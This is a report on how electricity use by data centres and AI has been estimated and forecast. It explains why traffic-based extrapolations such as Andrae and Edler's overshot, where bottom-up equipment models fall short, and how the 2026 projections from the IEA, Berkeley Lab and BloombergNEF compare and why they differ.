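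That conclusion depends on the unit. If the average workload became heavier, counting workloads understates both growth in service and efficiency. The range for 2022 is also wide, and the two periods overlap by three years. But American hardware data are consistent with the conclusion. Smith and her co-authors report that annual server shipments in the United States were between 2.8 and 3.4 million from the mid-2000s to 2016, and more than 6.5 million in 2022. The maximum draw of a typical two-processor server rose from 365 watts before 2014 to 600 watts in 2023. In the 2010s the number of servers had grown slowly and electricity per server had hardly changed, but both later rose faster.

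Large operators' electricity use grew quickly throughout. The IEA put the growth in large data centres' use at 20 to 40% a year, and Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that the four largest operators went from about 35 TWh in 2018 to more than 110 TWh in 2023, including their offices and other buildings. Falling consumption elsewhere had once offset this growth, but by 2023 little of that consumption remained. Companies' own internal data centres used over 60% of US server electricity in 2014 and only about 10% in 2023.

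Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that AI used 10 to 50 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2023. If the middle of their range for data centres is right, data centres used roughly 135 TWh more that year than in 2018, so AI accounted for less than two-fifths of the growth even if it used 50 TWh.

### Efficiency in AI computing

AI chips have improved faster than ordinary servers did in the 2010s. Google reported that the fourth generation of its TPU AI chip was 2.7 times as energy efficient as the third. Nvidia's chips have become more efficient while also using more power. A server with eight of its A100 chips, released in 2020, is rated at 6.5 kilowatts, and one with eight H100s, released in 2022, is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Each H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 312 trillion for the A100. Speed roughly tripled while power rose by 57%, so computing per joule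 doubled in about two years. A given power supply can therefore support more training with each generation of chips.

Lower-precision arithmetic also saves energy. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less exact, but it allows smaller circuits and moves less data, and moving data uses much of the energy. AI models tolerate the rounding well, and an H100 does twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. This gain is also limited, because 16 bits can be halved only four times before reaching one.

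Software has brought the largest energy savings. Developers have built smaller models that perform as well as older large ones, models that use only some of their parameters for each answer, and systems that process many users' requests together. The IEA estimates that software and hardware improvements together have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, down from 33 times as much a year earlier. That figure excludes training but includes cooling and idle machines, which many earlier estimates omitted.

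These comparisons assume a fixed task, but what users ask for has changed. The IEA notes that generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. If just 1% of requests take 1,000 times as much energy as the rest, the average request takes about 11 times as much as a simple one, enough to cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency.

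Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold that year, they delivered 15 times as much service, measured in tasks of a fixed kind. Major AI companies reported only three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. Heavier use per person and more training presumably account for much of the difference, but nobody publishes the data needed to tell how much each contributed.

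### Does cheaper computing raise electricity use?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When the extra use exceeds the saving, it is called Jevons' paradox. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires both an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people buy more of the service when it becomes cheaper.

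The effect of efficiency gains on electricity use depends on how elastic demand for computing is. Let ε be the percentage by which computing use rises when energy intensity falls by 1%. For larger changes, electricity use is proportional to intensity raised to the power 1 − ε. Suppose intensity halves. If ε is 0.5, computing use rises by 41% and electricity use falls by 29%. If ε is 1, computing use doubles and electricity use stays the same. If ε is 1.5, computing use nearly triples and electricity use rises by 41%.

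If cheaper computing caused all of the 6.5-fold growth in service from 2010 to 2018, ε was about 1.03. That is a rough upper limit, because some of the growth surely had other causes, such as smartphones and new Internet users. The true value was probably below 1, which would mean that efficiency gains saved electricity. This is good evidence against the claim that efficiency gains in computing always backfire. The same calculation for AI in 2025 gives an upper limit of about 1.2, so efficiency gains could have either reduced or increased electricity use. AI models also became more capable that year, so people would have used them more even at constant efficiency.

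There is little direct evidence about AI. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a Meta report that found the company's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. Meta was well placed to know, but one company's account cannot show how much electricity it would have used without the gains. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that halving the price of AI more than doubles its use, and describes this as empirical validation of Jevons' paradox. The result comes from a simulation, so it depends on how the simulated customers behave. Smith and her co-authors mention anecdotes of companies reconsidering a move to the cloud after prices rose, which suggests that demand responds to price. They call the relationship "not well understood".

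The size of the rebound probably also depends on the kind of saving. Chips cost their owners far more than the electricity they use. Better cooling saves only electricity, so it barely changes the price of an answer and should cause little rebound. Software that lets the same chip answer ten times as many questions reduces both the chip cost and the electricity cost of each answer, and AI's largest efficiency gains have been of this kind.

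Demand for computing may be more elastic in training than in inference. Smith and her co-authors expect developers to spend efficiency gains on larger models, because models have consistently improved with more computing. A developer with a fixed budget would buy twice as much computing if its price halved, and electricity use would not fall. Similarly, if a company has more demand than its grid connection can serve, more efficient chips let it serve more customers with the same electricity.

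If demand for AI levelled off, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would quickly cut electricity use. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) infers from companies' investment and its own projections that new uses such as agents must grow very fast. But investment reflects how much use companies expect, and they could be wrong.

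## Which methods produced the worst forecasts?

The worst forecasts came from analysts who estimated electricity use from something that was growing fast, such as Internet traffic. Analysts who counted equipment made smaller errors, but even one of the most respected models of this kind was 30 to 45% too low for 2023.

### Five kinds of model

In their 2025 review, Kamiya and Coroamă sort studies into five kinds by main method. Bottom-up models, such as Berkeley Lab's, start from counts of equipment. Aggregated totals add up consumption that companies or governments have measured or estimated. Proxy extrapolations extend one year's estimate forward using the growth of a stand-in quantity, such as traffic, and an assumed rate of efficiency gains. Hybrid studies combine methods without relying mainly on one. A few studies use other methods, such as simulating many interacting factors.

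Kamiya and Coroamă's own estimate for 2023 is 300 to 380 TWh. The table shows estimates for the same year from the three most common kinds of global study, including every scenario.

| Main method | Range for 2023 (TWh) | Average (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy extrapolation | under 200 to about 2,000 | 790 |
| Bottom-up | 210–500 | about 390 |
| Hybrid | 255–525 | about 365 |

They also rated each study's quality on a six-point scale. The studies differed too much for the fixed scoring scheme they had planned, so each of them rated every study by his own judgement and they then settled their disagreements. The seven studies with the lowest rating were all extrapolations and gave 480 to 2,000 TWh for 2023. The 22 studies with better ratings gave 190 to 560 TWh.

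The ratings are weaker evidence against extrapolation than they look. Kamiya and Coroamă used method as one of their criteria, so the ratings partly reflect method by design, and they knew which forecasts had already failed. The Shift Project's 2019 study and one by Liu and colleagues (2020) also both reused Andrae and Edler's model, so the low-rated studies were not independent of one another. However, extrapolations also have by far the widest ranges in the table, and those ranges don't depend on the ratings.

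Even a highly rated study can contain a poor projection. Kamiya and Coroamă rated the ITU's 2020 report "high" because its figures for 2015 and 2020 came from sound sources, but its projection for 2030, which consumption has already passed, came from one of Andrae's extrapolations.

The quality of a study depended little on where its authors worked. The worst studies came from a company (Huawei), a university (McMaster) and a think tank (the Shift Project), and the best came from a similar mix, including the telecoms companies Ericsson and Telia. Peer review did not guarantee quality either, since five of the nine peer-reviewed global estimates received one of the two lowest ratings.

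### Traffic times energy

The most influential extrapolation came from two researchers at Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015) estimated data centres' electricity use by multiplying their traffic by the electricity used per unit of traffic. The traffic, measured in exabytes (EB) of a billion gigabytes each, included data moving inside and between data centres as well as data going to users. Cisco, which makes network equipment, expected traffic inside and between data centres to grow by 23% a year from 2013 to 2018, and Andrae and Edler extended that rate to 2030.

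| | Best | Expected | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in 2030 (EB) | 80,000 | 107,000 | 156,000 |
| Electricity per EB in 2010 (TWh) | 0.135 | 0.14 | 0.142 |
| Yearly efficiency gain until 2021 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Yearly efficiency gain from 2022 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | 1,137 | 2,967 | 7,933 |

In the expected scenario, traffic grows 76-fold from 1,400 exabytes in 2010, while electricity use per exabyte falls by 80%. Total electricity use therefore rises about 15-fold, from 196 TWh to nearly 3,000 TWh.

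Much of that depends on the lower efficiency gain from 2022. If the earlier rates had continued to 2030, the same formula would have given about 1,800 TWh in the expected scenario and 420 TWh in the best. Andrae and Edler reasonably expected gains to slow as chipmakers found it harder to shrink transistors. But according to *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine's review of 46 publications and their sources, Andrae and Edler did not explain why they chose 5% and supported it with articles from online magazines.

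The larger error came earlier in the period. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020), citing Masanet and colleagues, reports that global Internet traffic grew more than tenfold from 2010 to 2018, while data centres' electricity use rose by 6%. Electricity per unit of traffic therefore fell by more than 24% a year. Andrae and Edler measured traffic slightly differently, but their most optimistic scenario assumed a much slower fall, of 15% a year. Their three scenarios looked like a wide range, but all of them assumed efficiency would improve too slowly, so even the lowest was well above what data centres used in 2020.

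Traffic is a poor proxy for data centres' electricity use, which depends mostly on how much their servers calculate and how much data they store. Sending a film takes little calculation but creates a lot of traffic, whereas an AI model's answer takes a lot of calculation and creates almost no traffic. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes of text. If it used the 0.24 watt-hours that Google reported for a median Gemini prompt, that would be 80 kWh per gigabyte sent to the user, nearly 600 times the 0.14 kWh that Andrae and Edler used for 2010. The comparison is rough because their figure also spreads the electricity over traffic inside data centres. A traffic-based model that overestimated the electricity used for video could still miss most of the electricity used for AI.

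Even in networks, electricity use doesn't closely follow traffic. In an interview with Tasoff, Masanet compared a network to a train, which uses most of its energy to move itself, so doubling the passengers adds little. Mytton and Ashtine point to the pandemic, when working from home suddenly increased traffic but operators such as Telefónica saw no matching rise in energy use. Over longer periods operators do add equipment, but they also replace old equipment with more efficient models. Ericsson's *Global electricity usage of ICT network operators*, which uses data from operators in thirty countries, finds that traffic has grown far faster than network electricity use.

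Andrae and Edler called their worst case for data centres "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" and thought economics would probably prevent it. They expected the electricity use of communication technology as a whole to be around the average of their best and expected scenarios. For data centres, that average would be about 2,050 TWh in 2030, more than four times their use in 2025.

By 2020 Andrae had cut his expected figure for 2030 to 974 TWh, a third of the original. But in *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030* he criticised other researchers for overestimating future power savings and for assuming that past power use could predict the next decade's. He was right, and growth since then has been faster than even his revised model implied.

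### From a scenario to the headlines

Forecasters had linked electricity use to traffic before the 2015 paper. In 2013 Corcoran and Andrae took Koomey's estimate of data centres' electricity use and raised its growth rate for 2011 and 2012 from 8% to 12% a year, because they expected new cloud services to increase demand. They then projected growth of 7.5%, 14% or 20% a year until 2017. Mytton and Ashtine found that Corcoran and Andrae had named the trends behind these rates, including network traffic, but had not shown how they calculated them. Andrae and Edler adapted these scenarios, and other people later used Andrae and Edler's version as the basis for their own.

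In 2018 a *Nature* news feature by a staff journalist used Andrae and Edler's results. The feature was not peer-reviewed, but it appeared in one of the world's best-known scientific journals. By February 2025 it had been cited more than 1,000 times, and Andrae and Edler's paper nearly 1,500 times.

In 2019 the Shift Project used the model to estimate that an hour of streaming video caused 3.2 kg of carbon dioxide emissions. *Le Monde* and *The Guardian* repeated the estimate, and other outlets reported that watching Netflix for half an hour caused the same emissions as driving almost four miles. A quick check would have raised doubts, because 3.2 kg corresponds to about 5 kWh at the average emissions per kWh that Andrae and Edler give for the world in 2010. Each stream would therefore need as much power as two or three electric heaters.

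In a 2020 fact-check published by the IEA and the climate news site Carbon Brief, Kamiya identified the causes of the overestimate. The Shift Project had used Andrae and Edler's outdated figures and had also confused bits with bytes. A byte is eight bits, and video stream speeds are usually given in megabits per second. A stream of 3 megabits per second transfers about 1.35 gigabytes in an hour, but reading the speed as megabytes per second gives 10.8 gigabytes. Kamiya and Coroamă put the whole overestimate at roughly a factor of 100. Confusing the units explains a factor of eight, so the energy figures and other assumptions must account for a factor of about twelve.

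The method would have been unsound even with the correct unit, because network energy does not rise in proportion to traffic. Mytton, in *Paper Notes*, criticises a later study of Internet use that acknowledged this and then calculated as if it did. The IEA article that the study cited in support had warned against using figures per gigabyte for streaming video.

Andrae's revisions spread less widely than his original numbers. In 2021 people were still quoting claims that data centres and communications could use 8 or even 20% of the world's electricity by 2030. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics traced the claims to Andrae and found that he also thought they were too high (*Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*).

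### Boundaries, growth rates and horizons

Andrae and Edler also drew their boundaries inconsistently. They counted traffic inside data centres but, as Mytton and Ashtine note, assigned the network equipment carrying it to a separate total for networks. Boundaries also differ between studies. In 2007 Koomey left out storage and network equipment. Researchers at Germany's Borderstep Institute have published data centre totals that include cryptocurrency mining, which Masanet and colleagues exclude.

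Estimates differed most on the electricity needed to send data over the Internet. Koomey and colleagues put it at 136 kWh per gigabyte in 2004, and Baliga and colleagues at 0.0064 kWh in 2011, more than 20,000 times less. Efficiency gains over those seven years could explain a factor of about ten, according to Kamiya and Coroamă. The remaining factor of 2,000 came from different boundaries and assumptions, and from methods that pushed one estimate up and the other down. Koomey's figure was far too high, even though his team produced it to counter the much higher one in *Forbes*.

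A later comparison of published estimates, *Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission* (2017), used only studies that met set criteria for accuracy. It estimated 0.06 kWh per gigabyte for 2015 and found that the figure had halved about every two years since 2000. Extending that trend back gives roughly 2.7 kWh for 2004 and 0.24 kWh for 2011, far from both early estimates. Halving every two years is a fall of 29% a year, whereas Andrae and Edler had assumed an annual fall of 5 to 15% for fixed networks.

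Compounding turns small differences in yearly growth rates into large differences in consumption. Over eight years, growth of 12% a year multiplies consumption by 2.5, while growth of 0.7%, the actual average from 2010 to 2018, multiplies it by 1.06. Belkhir and Elmeligi (2018) took a 12% rate from a market research company's projection and applied it for 32 years. They started from an estimate for 2008 that works out at about 254 TWh and reached 9,550 TWh in 2040, nearly 38 times as much. At 10% a year, they would have reached about 5,400 TWh. Nobody can know a growth rate to within two percentage points for three decades, so the result is very weak evidence about consumption in 2040.

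Published estimates likewise spread out as their target year gets further away. Mytton's slides on *Sources of data center energy estimates* give the ranges from his review with Ashtine. The highest estimate was 1.4 times the lowest for 2010, 6 times for 2020 and 13 times for 2030, even though these figures leave out every estimate above 2,000 TWh. Two of Andrae's 2019 papers gave similar estimates for 2025 (412 and 429 TWh) but very different ones for 2030 (974 and 1,929 TWh).

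Koomey and Masanet described four common mistakes in a 2021 article in the journal *Joule*. Analysts oversimplify, such as by underestimating efficiency gains. They treat traffic as if it were energy use, they project too far ahead, and they assume the whole system grows as fast as one part of it. Koomey told Tasoff, for example, that streaming could raise data centres' electricity use while lowering homes' use, because people would need fewer television set-top boxes. Andrae and Edler made at least the first three of these mistakes.

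Koomey (2021), in *Our new article published today in Joule*, describes the four problems as reasons people exaggerate computing's electricity use. Most of them can just as easily produce a forecast that is too low. An analyst can also oversimplify by assuming too much efficiency, or extend a flat trend too far into the future. Masanet acknowledged to Tasoff that he and Koomey had run into these problems in their own work.

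### Where bottom-up models fail

Masanet and colleagues' 2020 study of world data centres, a bottom-up model that Kamiya and Coroamă rated "high", projected consumption of 209.6 TWh for 2023 on the assumption that current trends would continue. That is 90 TWh below the bottom of Kamiya and Coroamă's range. Some of the gap may come from the starting point rather than from growth, because Borderstep put 2018 consumption at 310 to 330 TWh excluding cryptocurrency, compared with Masanet's 205. Either way, careful counting did not make the projection accurate. A bottom-up projection needs figures for future shipments, which the modeller has to extrapolate beyond the period covered by orders and market forecasts.

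Andrae's traffic-based forecast from the same year did better. His expected cases for 2020 and 2025 imply about 360 TWh for 2023, which is inside Kamiya and Coroamă's range. This was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. He started from 299 TWh in 2020, above the IEA's 200 to 250 TWh, and then assumed growth of less than 7% a year, which was too slow. Still, extrapolations do not always come out too high. Their results depend heavily on a few assumed rates, which Andrae had changed.

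Bottom-up estimates of current use have weaknesses too. Wang, Han and Wei (2025), in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers*, call the method unreliable because its inputs vary so much between sites. Server utilisation runs from under 10% to nearly 100%, and PUE from about 1.1 to over 2. A server that uses 36% of its maximum power when idle draws about 2.4 times as much at full load as at 10% load. Together with the range in PUE, this means identical servers could use over four times as much electricity at one site as at another. Many of these differences cancel out in a national total, but a wrong assumption about the average still makes the total wrong.

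Shipment counts also don't show whether a machine is running, idle or already scrapped. Many modellers estimate servers' power draw from a public database of laboratory tests, which covers more efficient servers than data centres typically own. Companies have the real figures but often treat them as trade secrets. Wang and colleagues add that some operators may under-report their consumption when regulators pressure them.

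Because of this secrecy, modellers rely on the same few data suppliers. Mytton and Ashtine found that 43% of the publications they reviewed cited IDC, the market research firm, and 30% cited Cisco. About a fifth of all the sources had dead links or references too vague to trace. One widely cited bottom-up study used IDC's data twice, once directly and once through an earlier study. Bottom-up studies may therefore agree partly because they share inputs, and their narrow range in 2023 does not by itself prove that they are accurate. In *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton doubted the lowest bottom-up figure for 2020, 196 TWh worldwide, because a survey-based study had put the European Union alone at 104 TWh.

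The most serious weakness is that a model omits any equipment it has no category for. In 2007 Koomey mentioned hyperscale data centres but left them out as insignificant, and a 2018 study projected that they would hold more than 40% of US servers by 2020. AI servers are even easier to underestimate because each one draws so much power. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary two-processor server. If only 2% of servers were of this kind, they would seem negligible in a count of machines but account for about a quarter of all servers' rated power.

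Forecasters can also hold on to an assumption after the evidence has changed. ARI, an American AI policy group, calls this "assumption drag" in describing electricity forecasters of the 1970s. They expected demand to keep growing as it had for two decades and overlooked signs that the economy was slowing. Berkeley Lab in 2016 and Masanet and colleagues in 2020 assumed instead that consumption would stay nearly flat. Koomey and Masanet now recommend replacing single forecasts with scenarios, including some that differ sharply from conventional wisdom. Under that approach, the bottom-up models of the 2010s would have included a scenario in which a new kind of server spread quickly, before shipment data showed that it had.

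## What do current projections for AI say, and why do they differ?

In the main projections published in 2026, data centres' electricity use roughly doubles worldwide between 2025 and 2030 and nearly triples in the United States. The projections are hard to compare because forecasters choose different target years, and some report terawatt-hours while others report gigawatts.

In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, consumption rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency's newest *World Energy Outlook*, from November 2026, gives a 2030 figure of about 1,000 TWh. This 5% increase is too small to mean much, and some of it may be rounding.

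For the United States, Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab project 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of national consumption. They list other estimates for 2030, including about 430 TWh from the IEA's 2025 work and 390 to 800 TWh from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

The highest figures come from BloombergNEF, an energy research firm. Its *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 2,354 TWh worldwide by 2035, 7% of all electricity. The firm also published forecasts for American data centres in July. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reported 194 GW for 2035, and *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reported 118 GW for 2030 and 207 GW for 2033.

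| Source | Region | Target year | Projection | Unit and scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Base Case | World | 2030 | 950 TWh | Energy, without cryptocurrency |
| IEA, November 2026, from Kitson | World | 2030 | about 1,000 TWh | Energy |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | World | 2035 | 2,354 TWh | Energy |
| Smith and colleagues | US | 2030 | 649 TWh (521–843) | Energy, without cryptocurrency |
| IEA, 2025, from Smith and colleagues | US | 2030 | about 430 TWh | Energy, without cryptocurrency |
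| EPRI, from Smith and colleagues | US | 2030 | 390–800 TWh | Energy |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026, from Walton | US | 2030 | 118 GW | Power, probably capacity |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026, from Walton | US | 2033 | 207 GW | Power, probably capacity |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026, from James | US | 2035 | 194 GW | Power, probably capacity |

Most of the gap between the two worldwide forecasts arises because BloombergNEF's runs to 2035, five years beyond the IEA's. Extending the growth in the IEA's Base Case to 2035 would give about 1,860 TWh, compared with BloombergNEF's 2,354 TWh. Most of the remaining difference comes from BloombergNEF's higher starting level. BloombergNEF describes its forecast as a fourfold increase, which implies a starting level of about 590 TWh, about a fifth higher than the IEA's. If that figure is for 2025, its forecast has consumption growing by 15% a year, compared with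 14% in the IEA's.

### Average draw or capacity

BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW could be higher or lower than Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh, depending on whether it measures average draw or connection capacity. Dividing 649 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 74 GW. If 118 GW is also an average draw, BloombergNEF's forecast is 59% higher. But Smith and colleagues estimate that their 649 TWh would require 148 GW of grid connections, since data centres use only about half the capacity they request. If 118 GW is connection capacity, BloombergNEF's forecast is 20% lower.

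BloombergNEF's figure of 118 GW for American data centres almost certainly refers to some kind of capacity. An average draw of 118 GW would amount to 1,034 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. It would also fit badly with BloombergNEF's own worldwide forecast, which rises from 590 TWh in 2025 to 2,354 TWh in 2035. If that growth is smooth, the world total would be about 1,180 TWh in 2030, and American data centres would account for almost 90% of it, compared with a little under half in 2024.

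The 194 GW figure for 2035 fails the same test. An average draw of 194 GW would use 1,700 TWh a year. If that were 20% of US electricity, the country would be using 8,500 TWh, more than twice its 2024 consumption.

"Capacity" can mean either the size of a site's grid connection or the smaller computing load the site is built for. If data centres drew on average 63% of the capacity BloombergNEF counts, its forecast of 118 GW would match Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh. At 50%, it would equal 517 TWh, just below the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range.

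### How a chip-based model works

A chip-based model is a bottom-up model that starts from the number of AI chips sold. The IEA and Berkeley Lab work from shipments of chips and servers. Smith and colleagues publish enough detail for readers to follow the calculation for 2030.

The forecasters begin with market researchers' projections, in which yearly shipments of AI accelerators rise from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. Nobody knows the exact specifications of chips that will go on sale in 2029, so the forecasters count future high-end GPUs in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a current chip. This works reasonably well because the supply of finished silicon limits production, and a chip's power rises with its silicon area. If Nvidia puts twice as much silicon in each chip and sells half as many, the forecast of electricity use hardly changes.

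The model next assigns the chips to servers, most of which hold two, four or eight GPUs. Shipments of servers with accelerators grow from 1.5 million in 2024 to 4.4 million in 2030. The model then adds up the servers still in service, assuming a five-year lifetime. The total is nearly 19 million in 2030, including AI servers that contain only ordinary processors.

The model then reduces each server's rated power to an average draw, which the published totals imply is about 2.1 kilowatts for an AI server in 2030. Nineteen million of these servers running all year would use about 357 TWh. Ordinary servers, storage and network equipment add roughly 120 TWh, which brings the total for computing equipment to 477 TWh. Multiplying by a national average PUE of 1.36 gives 649 TWh.

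An error in any of these factors affects the estimate of AI's share of the total, and the early ones are the hardest to check. Chip buyers place orders only six months to two years ahead. Market researchers' latest estimates of chips shipped in 2030 are as much as 50% lower than those used for the lab's 2024 report. In the second half of 2025, the researchers also raised their revenue forecasts substantially because they now expected companies to buy fewer but larger and more expensive chips.

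### Which assumptions matter most

Smith and colleagues ran their model again with some assumptions changed. The results show how much each assumption affects consumption in 2030.

| Case | What changes | TWh in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 649 | – |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer AI accelerators | 578 | −11% |
| Shorter lifetime | Four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| More custom chips | 15% more accelerators of companies' own design | 664 | +2% |
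| Higher inference energy | Idle power 30% of rated power instead of 20%; inference utilisation 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +21% |
| All low values together | | 521 | −20% |
| All high values together | | 843 | +30% |

Higher idle power and utilisation have the largest effect, and a short calculation shows why. In the model, training accounts for about 20% of AI servers' power by 2030 and inference for 80%. With training servers at 80% utilisation and inference servers at 20%, average utilisation is 32%. If a server draws 70% of its rated power when working and 20% when idle, its average draw is 0.32 × 70% + 0.68 × 20%, or 36% of rated power. With the higher values, average utilisation is 40% and the average draw is 46% of rated power. This 28% increase matches the one the lab reports for AI servers in this case.

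On these figures, idle power affects total electricity use more than utilisation does. Raising idle power alone would add about 90 TWh, while raising utilisation alone would add about 55 TWh. Most AI servers in the model are idle most of the time, so the electricity they use while idle is a large part of the total.

The size of each effect also depends on how far the lab moved the assumption. The lab raised idle power by half in the higher case but changed chip shipments by only 15%. A 1% change in shipments moves the total by about 0.7%, compared with less than 0.3% for idle power. Idle power has the largest effect on the results because researchers know so little about it.

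The 20% figure comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed it. Other industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster. The published forecast does not include a 50% case. By the same arithmetic, 50% would bring the total to about 920 TWh, well above the top of the published range. The experts offered this figure as a hypothesis, so it is weak evidence that consumption will be that high. Measurements at a few large inference sites would improve the forecast more than more market research would.

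Higher idle power would not change a forecast of capacity. The 782 TWh case has the same machines as the reference case and needs the same 148 GW of connections, but the machines use more of that capacity.

### Why similar models disagree

Berkeley Lab and the IEA use broadly the same method, but the lab's projection for the United States is about 50% higher than the one the IEA published in 2025. Their estimates for 2024 differ by only 12 TWh, so the disagreement is about growth. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments of servers and accelerators. The IEA made its projection in early 2025, and the lab used data from the end of that year.

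The IEA barely changed its worldwide Base Case when it updated it in 2026, so newer data cannot fully explain why the projections differ. US data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025 by Berkeley Lab's figures, which leaves about 251 TWh of the IEA's worldwide total for the rest of the world. If both projections were right, the rest of the world would use 301 TWh in 2030. Its use would grow by less than 4% a year, and the United States would account for almost 90% of worldwide growth. That is hard to believe when China, the Gulf states and the European Union are all planning large expansions, so either the lab's projection is too high or the IEA's is too low.

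The lab assumes that all custom AI chips go to the United States, which could be one source of error. The case with 15% fewer accelerators partly allows for this but still comes to 578 TWh, so the assumption would have to be badly wrong to close the gap.

The two organisations also treat obstacles differently. The IEA's Base Case allows for "real financial and physical frictions" that slow construction. Smith and colleagues assume that current trends continue and leave out changes in supply chains, regulation and the availability of grid power, which they say they could only guess at. Their 649 TWh is therefore closer to what the expected equipment would use if companies installed and powered all of it. A planner who thinks grid connections will be a serious obstacle has reason to expect a lower figure.

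A first test of these projections will come soon, because the lab's reference case has US data-centre consumption rising by 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. That increase of 68 TWh would be about as much as data centres worldwide added in 2025.

### BloombergNEF's revisions

BloombergNEF has raised its forecast of American capacity in 2035 twice in 15 months. In December 2025 it forecast 106 GW, which James notes was 36% more than in April, so the April figure was about 78 GW. In July 2026 it forecast 194 GW, 83% more than in December. The firm now expects more capacity in 2030 than it forecast for 2035 in April 2025.

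BloombergNEF must mostly have changed its view of the future or its method, because actual consumption did not change nearly enough in seven months to justify its last revision. By Berkeley Lab's estimate, US data centres used 22% more electricity in all of 2025 than in 2024. Walton says BloombergNEF's July forecast for 2030 came from a chip-based model, so a new method may account for some of the increase. The 207 GW that Walton reports for 2033 is higher than the 194 GW for 2035. Unless the firm expects capacity to shrink, the two numbers come from different scenarios or measure different things.

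Over ten years, growing only six or seven percentage points a year faster produces an 83% increase, so the firm's forecasts for 2030 deserve more weight than those for 2035.

### What could hold demand down

Chip production sets the firmest limit for the next year or so. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and a new factory takes about two years to start production. The IEA cites analysts who calculate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027.

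If those servers drew an average of 36% of their rated power, as in the calculation above, and ran at sites with the PUE of 1.145 that Berkeley Lab estimates for AI, each year's production would add about 90 TWh to annual consumption. In the lab's reference case, US consumption grows by 68 TWh in 2026 and by about 80 TWh a year over the following two years. Some of this growth comes from ordinary servers, but US sites would still need most of the AI servers that the world can make.

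A developer can build a data centre in two or three years, according to the IEA, but getting power equipment and a grid connection can take longer. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines can take about five, and a grid connection can take five to ten in many places. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), an account of the IEA's November report, reports that the grid has replaced chip supply as the main bottleneck.

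Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas, but they must compete for scarce turbines. Without the grid as backup, they also need generating capacity 30 to 70% above their demand. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite tracking shows that land clearing or construction has begun at only about a fifth of the American projects.

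Finance could quickly become a limit on growth. The IEA estimates that the growth it projects requires $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers, so that would pay for about 80 to 100 GW. Leading cloud companies announced capital spending of $715 billion for 2026, which is 75% more than the year before and nearly all the cash their businesses generate. Further growth therefore depends on lenders and shareholders. Share prices of smaller AI cloud companies fell sharply between October 2025 and February 2026, which suggests that investors' support could weaken.

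Local opposition is growing too. It blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centres. Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, argued that month that either the forecast growth or the opposition would have to yield. Developers can move a blocked project elsewhere, so unless many states follow New York, opposition probably changes where data centres use electricity more than how much they use.

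The effects of these limits can't be added together, because the tightest one determines how much gets built. If memory supply allows only 25 GW of new servers a year, a limit of 40 GW on new grid connections makes no difference. The IEA expects the physical limits to ease after 2030 as manufacturers and grid companies expand, so most of them would delay growth without preventing it. A loss of investor confidence could hold back growth for longer, because companies would cancel orders for chips and turbines as well as buildings.

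### What could push demand higher

The IEA thinks AI agents could push electricity consumption above its projections after 2030, because they can work continuously with no user waiting. Someone has to read a chatbot's answer, which limits how many questions people ask, but human attention doesn't limit the use of agents in the same way.

Operators could also get more electricity from the connections they already have. Smith and colleagues report that the industry is trying to use more of its connection capacity by improving power systems and managing demand. If data centres used 70% of 148 GW instead of 50%, they would consume about 907 TWh a year without utilities having to approve another connection. Long grid queues therefore limit energy use less than they limit the number of new sites.

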